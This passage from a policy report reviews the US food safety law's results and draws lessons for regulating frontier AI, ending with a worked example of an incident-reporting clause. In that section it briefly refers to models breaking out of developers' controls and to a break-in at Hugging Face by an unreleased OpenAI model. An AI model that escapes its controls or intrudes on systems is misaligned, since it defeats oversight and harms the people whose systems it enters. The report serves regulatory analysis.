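The rates also include illness from meat and poultry, which the Act left to the Department of Agriculture. An increase in illness from chicken could therefore offset a decrease in illness from foods the Act covers, such as peanut butter.

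### Outbreaks and recalls

Outbreak investigations allow a closer look because they can often identify the food responsible, but they cover only a small share of illnesses. *Surveillance for Foodborne Disease Outbreaks* reports about 800 outbreaks a year, with about 15,000 illnesses. That is fewer than one in 600 of the estimated 9.4 million illnesses from known germs each year.

*Trends in foodborne outbreaks and outbreak-associated illnesses using a Bayesian trend model* (Bazaco, Batz and colleagues, 2026) tracked outbreaks by food from 1998 to 2018. The last five years had about ten fewer *Salmonella* outbreaks a year from eggs than the first six, and about five fewer outbreaks a year from meat, mostly beef, of the *E. coli* strain that had contaminated spinach in 2006. But there were nearly two more *Listeria* outbreaks a year from dairy products, mainly because of foods such as cheese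 and ice cream.

The improvements have little to do with the FSMA. Bazaco and colleagues link the fall in egg outbreaks to the FDA's separate egg rule, and the fall in beef outbreaks to the Department of Agriculture's 1994 decision to treat ground beef containing that strain as unfit for sale. Egg outbreaks were already declining before the egg rule took effect, perhaps because producers began preparing when the FDA proposed it in 2004. The FSMA covers cheese and ice cream factories, but the data end in 2018, when the smallest companies had only just started to comply.

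Both successes followed narrow rules aimed at one germ in one kind of food. Such rules may work better than the company-written plans the GMA preferred, but they are also much easier to evaluate, because researchers know exactly which outbreaks to count.

Recalls are even harder to interpret. *Exploring Risk Factors of Recall-Associated Foodborne Disease Outbreaks in the United States* credits the Act with a steady decline in recalls from January 2009 to December 2019. The decline began two years before the Act and more than seven years before the factory rule took effect, so something else must explain at least part of it. Fewer recalls could mean either that food was cleaner or that companies and inspectors were finding less of the contamination.

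A stronger study would need a comparison group, like the one in *An economic evaluation of the Whole Genome Sequencing source tracking program*. That paper examines another change from the same years, the FDA's use of genetic sequencing to match germs from patients with germs from food. It compares germs that laboratories sequenced with germs they did not. A researcher could study the FSMA similarly by comparing seafood and juice plants, which had needed safety plans for years, with factories that first needed them under the Act.

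### What the FDA knows about its own rules

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the nine main rules under the Act. GAO's *Food Safety* (2026) found that the FDA had never assessed whether the rules prevent illness. FDA officials said they had put issuing the rules ahead of measuring the results.

The FDA began choosing measures of the law's results in 2016 but set the work aside for other priorities, including the pandemic. In October 2024 it created an office to evaluate its food programme. The health department laid off key staff from that office in March 2025, and by May the office no longer existed.

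The FDA publishes how many inspected factories have a written safety plan. Compliance was fairly high from 2018 to 2024, but a plan can look complete and still miss an important hazard. GAO found that the FDA had fully completed 41 of the 46 tasks GAO identified in eight sections of the Act. One of the unfinished tasks is the official guidance on writing a plan for human food. The FDA has published draft chapters since 2016 but has finalised none of them, and it lists other chapters as "coming soon".

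### Inspections

GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (January 2025) compares the number of inspections with what the Act requires. In fiscal year 2019, the FDA missed about 7 percent of the high-risk US factories due for inspection. After the pandemic began, that share rose to 40 percent in 2020 and 49 percent in 2021, and it reached 74 percent for other US factories. The FDA was still working through the resulting backlog in August 2024.

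Even these figures overstate how many inspections the agency carried out. Nearly a third of the domestic inspections it counted were only attempts, in which an inspector arrived to find the factory closed for the day or out of business. The health department's inspector general had criticised these failed visits in 2017. They help the FDA keep its list of factories up to date, but they provide no information about how the factories make food.

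The FDA has never come close to its target for foreign inspections. The Act required it to increase them each year until they reached 19,200 in 2016, and the FDA treats that number as still in force. From 2018 to 2023 it averaged 917 inspections a year. Its best year was 2019, with 1,727, and in 2021 it conducted 64. The agency also usually notifies foreign factories before it visits, partly so that they will be operating when the inspector arrives.

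Staff shortages explain much of this. In July 2024 the FDA had 432 food investigators for the whole world, and only 20 specialised in foreign inspections. Nearly a quarter of the 432 were already eligible to retire, and training a replacement takes about two years.

Funding also affects how many foreign inspections the FDA can do. FDA officials told GAO that an average foreign inspection costs about $38,700, so 19,200 of them would cost over $740 million a year. The FDA's own analysis in 2023 suggested that 4,695 would be the best number, alongside its other checks on imports. Raising the number from 917 to that level would cost roughly $146 million more a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the fees in the House bill, which were not in the Senate's, would have raised about $230 million a year. Congress might have cut the FDA's ordinary budget in return, and inspectors take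 time to train, but the fees were large enough to have made a real difference.

### Recall orders and suspensions

The FDA has seldom used the Act's two strongest powers. It first suspended a factory's registration in November 2012, when it stopped Sunland, a New Mexico peanut butter maker, from selling food after a *Salmonella* outbreak. It first ordered a recall in April 2018, when Triangle Pharmanaturals, a Nevada company, refused to withdraw contaminated products made from kratom, a plant that people take as a supplement.

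The Act's powers can be useful even though the FDA rarely uses them. A company that knows the FDA can order a recall gains little by refusing a request for one, and companies usually recall products before they are ordered to. But most companies cooperated before the Act too, so the recall power may have changed less than its campaigners suggested.

### Whether small companies paid more

If large manufacturers supported the Act to burden their rivals, small companies should have fared worse than large ones since it took effect. Before the factory rule was final, the FDA expected businesses with 20 or fewer employees to bear about three-fifths of its yearly cost, but GAO's audits do not cover what companies of different sizes actually spent or whether any closed because of the rules.

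To test whether the rule was driving small companies out, researchers could compare businesses just below the $1 million sales limit, which don't need a full safety plan, with those just above it. If it was, more of those above the limit should have closed or sold to a bigger firm. This would be a better test than counting closures, because small food businesses fail for many reasons. The Act also made the FDA study how food production and illness were spread across businesses of different sizes. The agency finished that study in August 2015, a month before the final rule, so repeating it now would show which sizes of business have gained.

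The missing guidance probably hurts small companies most. A large manufacturer can pay specialists to work out what the FDA wants, while a small one may have to guess. GAO interviewed 17 groups, including trade associations, consumer groups and state regulators, and 13 of them wanted more guidance. That suggests large companies didn't see the lack of guidance as an advantage.

### Cuts since 2025 and the lettuce outbreak

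The FDA's capacity has shrunk further since GAO counted its inspectors. The Trump administration set out to remove 3,500 jobs at the agency. It spared inspectors but cut more than half of the staff who booked their travel, according to *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (Perrone, 2026). Foreign food inspections fell by 17 percent in fiscal year 2025, to 1,140. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) reported that this was the lowest total since 2011, apart from the pandemic. About two dozen current and former officials blamed the staff cuts.

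Some of the decline began before Trump returned to office. FoodNavigator-USA's *GAO and senators slam FDA food inspection shortfalls* (2025) describes senators objecting at that time to the FDA's plans to cut funding for state and local food safety programmes. States carry out some inspections for the FDA, so cutting their funding can also mean fewer inspections.

The government has also cut back its monitoring of foodborne illness. In July 2025 FoodNet stopped requiring states to report six of the eight germs it had been tracking, according to Food Safety Magazine. States must still report *Salmonella* and toxin-producing *E. coli*, but reporting is now optional for *Listeria*, which can be deadly and has caused several outbreaks from factory-made food. Other systems still record some of these infections, but researchers will find it harder to extend the trends in the table above.

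Tracking *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, also became optional. A year later it caused its largest American outbreak on record, with 12,883 cases in 21 states, according to ABC News' *Parasitic outbreak linked to iceberg lettuce is over* (2026). The FDA traced the outbreak to iceberg lettuce from a Taylor Farms site in Guanajuato, Mexico. Perrone reports that FDA inspectors reached the site about a month after the recall of 17 July 2026, and had last been there in 2019. The FDA also had to retract a faulty test result that had seemed to show the parasite on the company's lettuce. It remained confident about the source, while Mexican authorities said they had found no contamination there. ABC7 Los Angeles' *US officials declare an end to record-setting cyclospora outbreak* (2026) reported that the outbreak's origin was still unknown when officials declared it over on 11 September.

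More frequent inspections might not have prevented it, because an inspector who visits for a few days can easily miss a parasite that arrives in irrigation water months later. But officials would have known more about the farm, and getting there sooner would have given them a better chance of finding the source. The traceability rule, which the FDA had postponed to 2028, also covers leafy greens.

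### What each reading predicts

| | If the industry mainly weakened the law | If the industry mainly improved it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Companies write them but change little | Companies write them and contamination falls | Most inspected factories have plans; the FDA has not measured their effect |
| Inspections | Rare, with little money behind them | Frequent enough to keep companies careful | Nearly on schedule at home until 2020; far below target abroad |
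| Illness | Little change | A fall in illness from the foods covered | No clear fall overall; no good figures for the foods covered |
| Small companies | Lose ground to large ones | Cope with workable rules | No good evidence either way |

The GMA probably deserves some blame for closing off fees as a source of money for the FDA, and much less for what happened afterwards. The inspection figures are the evidence that best fits the capture reading, since the GMA opposed fees and rigid inspection schedules, and the FDA ended up with too little money and too few inspections. But the GMA had also asked Congress for a larger, tax-funded FDA budget, and Congress didn't provide enough. The industry also had no obvious part in the pandemic or the 2025 layoffs.

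The high number of written plans is slightly better evidence that the industry contributed expertise, since it suggests that the rule was practical enough for companies to follow. But companies would also be quick to write plans that demanded little of them, so the high number could mean either that the rule was practical or that it was undemanding.

### Weak text, missing money and poor management

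The Act's problems have different causes in different places. Inside the United States, inspections before the pandemic were limited mainly by the Act's text. The FDA nearly met the schedule, but the schedule required a visit to each high-risk factory only once every three years. The House bill would have required at least one a year. The Senate's wording, which was closer to what the GMA wanted, clearly made inspections less frequent.

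The law's requirements for foreign food were demanding, perhaps absurdly so. Former FDA regulators told Perrone that the target of 19,200 inspections was unachievable and that Congress had never properly funded it. A tougher law would not have helped. The impossible target may even have done some harm, because once the FDA was certain to miss it, the agency could no longer use it to plan or to show Congress how much money a realistic programme needed.

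The FDA's management is responsible for other failures. After years of requests from GAO for a realistic target, the agency calculated that 4,695 foreign inspections would be best, but it didn't send the analysis to Congress or use the number in its own planning. Congress might not have paid for the extra inspections even if it had seen the analysis. In August 2024, officials told GAO that they planned no further action.

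## When industry drafting can serve the public, and what safeguards it needs

When Congress wrote the FSMA, it could compare three detailed sets of proposals, and the FDA had scientists who could judge them. Legislators working on AI have less to check a developer's draft against. How far they can rely on such a draft depends partly on conditions in the industry, and frontier AI in 2026 differs from food in 2010 in several important ways.

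### Food in 2010 and frontier AI in 2026

| Condition | Food around 2010 | Frontier AI in 2026 | Relying on the industry's text for AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of firms | 164,805 registered domestic facilities, from canneries to bakeries | A few leading developers with similar products; the June House draft named four | Riskier, because few firms are outside the talks and able to object |
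| Science of hazards and controls | Decades of experience with hazard plans; measurable targets for some foods | No agreed way to measure the most severe risks | Riskier, because a lax draft is harder to recognise |
| How harm appears | Usually within days or weeks; public laboratories can often trace it | Some failures become public quickly, others stay inside the company | Riskier, because a bad rule may go unnoticed |
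| Legal liability | In most states, sellers of contaminated food are liable even if they were careful | Courts have settled little, and causes are hard to prove | Riskier, because developers may not pay for the harm a lax rule allows |
| Losses from a competitor's failure | The 2006 spinach outbreak cut demand for all leafy greens | Customers can switch to another developer, but a disaster could bring restrictions on everyone | Unclear |
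| Organised opponents | Consumer groups with foundation money, victims' families, small farms | Several advocacy groups, with some political money from developers | Somewhat riskier |
| Public capacity | The FDA had its own scientists and inspectors, though too few | Small testing bodies that mostly need developers' permission | Riskier, especially in the United States |

Having few AI developers makes regulation easier in some ways, because a government can question four companies closely and a rule doesn't have to suit thousands of different factories. But *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) cites a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few companies, when those companies were all in one industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry.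 A regulator of frontier AI would probably meet all four conditions, which help officials and companies learn to trust each other but also make capture and corruption easier.

It is harder to say how much AI developers lose when a competitor causes harm. If one company's chatbot gives dangerous advice, customers may move to another. But a catastrophe could lead governments to restrict the whole industry, which gives every developer a reason to want careful competitors. Ayres and Braithwaite describe firms following their trade association's advice to cooperate with a rule because they fear a political backlash and harsher regulation. That fear depends on harsher regulation seeming likely, however, and some AI companies and investors are spending heavily on elections to make it less likely.

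Experts disagree most about what to do when the science is unsettled. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter discuss the political scientist Nolan McCarty's argument that regulators of a very complex industry may have to rely on its information, even though the industry will use this to its advantage. The public may still be better off than if the government banned the activity or left it alone. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, replies to such arguments that regulators in many industries are openly adversarial, and that companies should not set the agenda. The two positions are partly compatible, because officials can use a company's information without letting it set the agenda.

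### Drug approval as another source of information

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses mainly on how the FDA controls medicines. A company cannot market a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the company has to produce evidence that the drug is safe and works. Citing the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, the institute argues that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A government that can demand such evidence has less need of a company's draft. Food regulation is weaker here because a factory can start production before anyone at the FDA has read its safety plan.

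The institute doubts that drug-style approval would suit general-purpose models. Such approval works best for a particular use, where testers know what the product is supposed to do. Nobody can list in advance every harm that a general-purpose model might cause. The institute therefore suggests that financial regulation may be a better guide, because it deals with risks to a whole system.

The report quotes others who were more confident. Markus Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to need a licence before widely deploying a frontier model, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Senate for a licensing agency and independent audits. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson warned that licensing would cause "technological stagnation". The institute asked whether licensing of the kind Microsoft had lobbied for would favour established companies. In July 2024 it thought compulsory approval before release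 was a distant prospect. That looks less certain now that senators have discussed a power to block unsafe models.

### What governments can check for themselves

The US testing centre, CAISI, has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current funding at $11 million, and IFP, a think tank, puts its operating budget at $15 million. All three figures are below the $20 million that Anthropic gave to one political group.

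The administration has asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $28 million in fiscal year 2027. The same request would cut funding for the laboratories of the centre's parent agency, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the government might lose other measurement experts even as it gains AI testers. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in January that the centre could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026). In June a House committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

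The centre has problems besides money. ABC News reports that one director lost the job within days of starting in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the centre has stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear officials could change or suppress findings the industry disliked.

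The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office employed more than 125 people, though many of them work on research funding and other policy. The Commission can demand information from developers and fine them, which neither the British institute nor the American centre can do. Britain has the money to judge a technical draft but little legal power over developers, and the US federal government is short of both.

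All three also face what the AI Now Institute calls an infrastructure conflict of interest. Testing large models takes a great deal of computing power, and the main American suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which also sell AI products that a regulator would have to oversee. The FDA did not have to rent laboratories from the food companies it regulated.

### Publishing who supplied the wording

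The easiest safeguard to adopt is a public record of which outsiders proposed or supplied each part of a draft. The tracked changes from the White House review of the FDA's factory rule came close, but they did not show whether anyone outside the government had asked for the cuts. Since June 2024, German ministries have had to state in the notes to a bill whether lobbyists contributed substantially to it. A similar rule in California would have obliged Senator Wiener's office to say who proposed the September cuts to SB 53.

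There is little evidence on whether such records improve laws. A lobbyist can stay out of the record by describing a change over the telephone and letting an aide write it, so the record should cover requests as well as wording. Publication could do harm if legislators rejected a good suggestion because a company had made it. Asking legislators to explain why they accepted or refused each major request would help reduce that risk.

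### A seat for a public interest group

Ayres and Braithwaite propose giving a public interest group a formal place in regulation, an arrangement they call tripartism. They model a regulator and a company as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. Cooperation can develop when the same people meet repeatedly, because each can punish the other's betrayal the next time. But repeated meetings also let them make corrupt or overly friendly deals. Rotating officials and limiting their discretion would discourage such deals but also make useful cooperation harder.

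Under tripartism a third party watches the other two. The group has three rights:

- It can see all the information that the regulator can see.
- It takes part when the regulator negotiates with the company.
- It can sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

The first right matters most for drafting, because a group without it could read a clause closely and still not know which past failures the clause would not cover.

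The company might win over the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite want other groups to have the same information and to compete for the seat. The group need not be a charity, and they suggest that car rental firms could be good defenders of rules on car quality. For AI, hospitals, banks or a company like Hugging Face might fill this role, since they have technical staff and would suffer if a safety rule failed. Some of these companies also have business ties with developers, which they should disclose.

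Ayres and Braithwaite call their case "purely theoretical". They designed tripartism for enforcing existing rules, and say that one group would be too narrow a basis for public participation in writing new ones. A critique, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that they underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. That is a fair concern in AI, where Anthropic has helped to fund the campaign for safeguards. Secrecy is also a difficulty because some details about a model could help an attacker. But three outside investigators read unedited records at OpenAI's offices in 2026, so vetted outsiders can evidently review sensitive records.

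### Negotiated rulemaking

American law already has a formal procedure for writing rules with the people they affect. Schuck and Kochevar (2014), in *Reg Neg Redux*, explain how it works under an act of 1990:

1. The agency considers whether the rule will affect a limited number of identifiable interests, and whether they are likely to agree within a fixed time.
2. It publishes a notice that lists those interests and proposes people to represent them. Anyone it has overlooked can apply to join.
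3. A committee, normally of no more than 25 people and always including someone from the agency, tries to agree on a text.
4. If the committee succeeds, the agency normally uses its text as the proposed rule, but does not have to.
5. The agency takes public comments and writes the final rule, which people can challenge in court as usual.

Supporters expected the procedure to save time and prevent lawsuits. *Assessing Consensus* (Coglianese, 1997) examined the 35 federal rules that agencies had completed through negotiation by the end of 1996, fewer than one in a thousand of all final rules. The 12 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had finished took 2.8 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for its substantial rules in general. Including three unfinished rules raised the average for negotiated rules to at least 3.1 years. An earlier study had found that negotiation saved the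 EPA about 11 months, but it covered only four negotiated rules.

The record on lawsuits was worse. Half of the 12 negotiated rules were challenged in court, compared with 35 percent of EPA rules under two major statutes. Some challengers had not been on the committee that negotiated the rule. The EPA negotiated a rule on cleaner petrol with oil companies, car makers, renewable fuel producers and environmental groups, but not with the owners of tank trucks, who sued because the rule could hold them liable. The oil companies' trade association, which had taken part in the negotiations, also sued.

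Schuck and Kochevar object that agencies may have chosen to negotiate the rules that were most likely to be slow and disputed anyway. Coglianese saw little sign of this, but 12 rules are too few to be sure. Freeman and Langbein, in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*, thought that most claims on either side were still largely untested. There is better evidence about the burden on participants. A study cited by Schuck and Kochevar found that participants in negotiated rulemaking spend nearly twice as much, relative to their resources, as those in the ordinary process.

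Negotiation may also weaken the agency. In 1996 Judge Richard Posner criticised an Education Department official for promising student loan companies that the department would follow a negotiated text unless it had compelling reasons not to, which sounded to him like "an abdication of regulatory authority to the regulated". The legal scholar William Funk made a similar complaint about the EPA's limits on wood stove smoke. He said a committee had bargained over the limits and the EPA had then presented them as technical judgments, so its published reasons were "a fictional narrative". Schuck and Kochevar reply that public comments and judges would expose a negotiated rule that harmed the public. Their reply is only partly convincing, because judges mostly check whether an agency had the authority and gave adequate reasons, and Funk's complaint is that an agency can supply those reasons after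 the bargaining is done.

Schuck and Kochevar think negotiation is most useful when the parties are easy to identify and willing to compromise, and when ordinary rulemaking has become very slow. Frontier developers are easy to identify, but the people a dangerous model might harm could be almost anyone. Negotiation would therefore be better suited to deciding what an incident report should contain than to deciding how much risk is acceptable.

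### An independent drafter

A government can also appoint independent drafters and let companies comment on the text, so that companies have to persuade someone who can refuse their requests. The EU did this for its code of practice, although developers had extra meetings with the drafters and could threaten not to sign.

The United States tried something similar in the 1970s. Schuck and Kochevar describe how the Consumer Product Safety Commission could hire an outside organisation, called an offeror, to write a product safety standard that the Commission might then make compulsory. In 1973 the trade association of lawn mower makers asked the Commission to adopt the industry's own standard, but the Commission chose Consumers Union to write one. Consumers Union delivered its draft in 1975, but the Commission took until 1979 to publish a final rule, which covered only walk-behind mowers. Congress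 abolished the offeror procedure in 1981.

Independent drafting kept the mower makers' text from becoming the starting point, but the process was slow and the result was narrower than the draft. Companies commenting on someone else's draft also have a reason to exaggerate, like the biased adviser in the economists' model, so the drafter needs a way to check their claims.

### A strict rule if talks fail

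If failed talks mean no rule, a company that doesn't want one can block it by refusing to agree. A statute can prevent this by including a strict default rule that takes effect on a fixed date unless the parties agree on another rule and the regulator accepts it.

Ayres and Braithwaite provide the theory behind this. They want governments to offer self-regulation first but make clear that they will move to stricter methods if it fails. Governments would then enforce the rules that companies have written for themselves, next impose detailed rules of their own, and finally apply penalties that officials have no discretion to waive. The prospect of these stricter methods gives companies a reason to make self-regulation work.

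A dispute over air pollution at the Grand Canyon shows how a default can improve an agreement. In 1991 the EPA proposed that a nearby coal-fired power station cut its sulphur emissions by 70 percent, averaged over 30 days. The owners faced an estimated cost of $2 billion, while environmental groups wanted a 90 percent cut averaged over three hours. After two months of talks the two sides agreed on 90 percent averaged over a year. The cut was deeper than the EPA had proposed, and the owners gained freedom over its timing. Both sides had a reason to negotiate because they disliked the default, which was the EPA's proposal. If the default had been what the environmental groups wanted, they would have had no such reason.

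The threat also has to be credible. Ayres and Braithwaite note that a regulator whose only power is to close a television station will hardly ever use it, and the station's owners know this. The EU's postponement of duties for high-risk AI systems is also discouraging, because companies that expected the delay were right not to hurry. A default is more likely to survive if companies could tolerate it, so a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is a better choice than a ban on new models.

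### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces legislators to review a clause. This is useful in AI because hazards change quickly and agencies are reluctant to reopen a finished rule. But an expiry date on the wrong clause can strengthen the industry.

The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees from drug companies fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. The FDA negotiates these fees with the industry every five years, then reports to companies on how it used the money and whether it met its deadlines. Because the FDA would lose so much of its income if an agreement lapsed, it is badly placed to refuse what companies ask for.

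Letting the concession expire while keeping the duty is safer. An exemption for smaller developers, for example, could end after three years unless the regulator found that it had caused no serious problems. Those who wanted to keep it would have to produce evidence. Congress set no such date for the food law's small-farm exemption. The House draft of June 2026 does something similar by limiting its override of state AI laws to three years. Companies would complain, with some reason, that they can't plan around rules that may change, and each renewal would bring another round of lobbying.

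### Paying for public expertise

An official who understands the technology can spot a weak clause and tell when a company's objection is sound. AI companies sometimes support funding for this expertise. OpenAI, for example, has asked policymakers to give the US testing centre more money, according to ABC News. But the GMA also supported a larger FDA budget, and the agency still ended up with too few inspectors, so general industry support can't replace a secure source of money.

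If the regulator's funding comes from developers, Congress should set the fee by law and not let developers negotiate how the regulator spends it. The law should also protect the regulator's right to publish its results, since a larger budget would do little for public debate if the findings stayed secret.

Industry hiring of former officials is harder to regulate. The AI Now Institute notes that Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation as head of the FDA. Officials who hope for a job like that may avoid offending the industry. But strict limits on later employment can discourage the most skilled people from working for the government, especially in a field that changes as fast as AI.

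Moss and Carpenter list cheaper measures, including independent experts from varied backgrounds, a role for state officials in federal rulemaking, and "devil's advocates" inside agencies. A devil's advocate at an AI agency could list the known incidents that each clause of a company's draft would not cover. This would cost one or two salaries. Moss and Carpenter say research on preventing capture is still at an early stage, so nobody can say yet how much a devil's advocate would achieve.

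### Delay, cost and lost cooperation

The most serious objection to these safeguards is that they take time, and people have no protection while the talks continue. A strict default partly answers this objection if it applies during the talks as well as after they fail. A government can also save the slower procedures for clauses that decide who is covered, what counts as a violation and how large the penalties are, and settle minor details, such as the format of a form, without a committee.

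The cost to governments is small. Even the proposed increase for the US centre is only $17 million a year. The burden on public interest groups is a bigger problem, because a group with five employees can't spend months in negotiations without neglecting its other work. Governments would have to pay for its time, as the EU does for some members of its standards committees.

Developers, who give the British and American testers access voluntarily, might also cooperate less if every suggestion went into a public record or a hostile group sat in the room. Ayres and Braithwaite partly answer this concern. They say that inspectors who behave like tough police officers learn little, but that people have less reason to volunteer information to an agency that never punishes anyone. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take an inspector aside and explain that head office had refused to pay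 for a repair but would pay if the inspector insisted. Safety staff at an AI company might welcome a regulator for the same reason, but only if it had some power. The US testing centre has none, so it could lose access by annoying developers. Congress would need to give it a legal right of access before imposing the more confrontational safeguards.

### A clause on reporting incidents

Suppose that a developer sends a legislator this invented clause:

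> A developer shall report to the Office any serious incident involving a deployed model within 15 days of confirming that the incident occurred.

Suppose also that the bill defines "serious incident" well, including cases where a model breaks out of its developer's controls. Two phrases still narrow the clause. "A deployed model" leaves out models the company is still training or testing. "Confirming" lets the company decide when the 15 days begin.

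The first phrase would have excluded the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. The second would allow a company to investigate for months before reporting anything. A developer could defend both in good faith, because models under development fail frequently, early alarms are often false, and thousands of trivial reports could hide the important ones. But the definition of a serious incident already excludes trivial cases, and a company can mark an early report as provisional.

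| Safeguard | "A deployed model" | "Confirming that the incident occurred" |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the source | A reader who remembers the Hugging Face break-in may object | Most readers would take it for routine wording |
| Public interest group | Would notice if it had seen records of failures in testing | Would notice if it had seen how long past investigations took |
| Negotiated rulemaking | Someone would probably notice, but the developer could refuse to drop it | The committee might accept it in exchange for dropping the other phrase |
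| Independent drafter | Would probably start from the hazards and never write it | Might adopt it after companies explained how often alarms are false |
| Strict default | Would not reveal it, but would make the developer readier to drop it | The same |
| Expiry date | Would probably miss it, even at renewal | Would reveal it at renewal if reports gave the date of the first alarm |
| Public expertise | Staff who had tested unreleased models would notice | Staff who had handled incidents would notice |

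Expiry dates are a poor safeguard against the first phrase. If companies never have to report incidents with unreleased models, the Office will have no such reports when the clause comes up for renewal, and legislators may conclude that there were no incidents. A strict default applies only if the talks fail, and they will succeed if nobody notices either phrase.

Public expertise and a well-informed outside group are the most likely to catch both phrases. A strict default would then help to get them removed. The revised clause might read:

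> A developer shall report to the Office any serious incident involving a model that it is training, testing, using or offering to others, within 72 hours of having reasonable grounds to believe that the incident occurred, and shall correct the report as it learns more.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a similar test. The reporting period began once a developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had happened.

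Fixing such phrases before a bill passes has become more important in the United States. Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, as the AI Now Institute explains. If Congress had passed the developer's version, a federal agency might argue that "deployed" includes models that only the company's own staff use, but a judge would be free to disagree. The institute recommends that Congress expressly authorise the agency to interpret unclear terms. That would let the agency correct a bad phrase later, although developers would then lobby the agency over its meaning.
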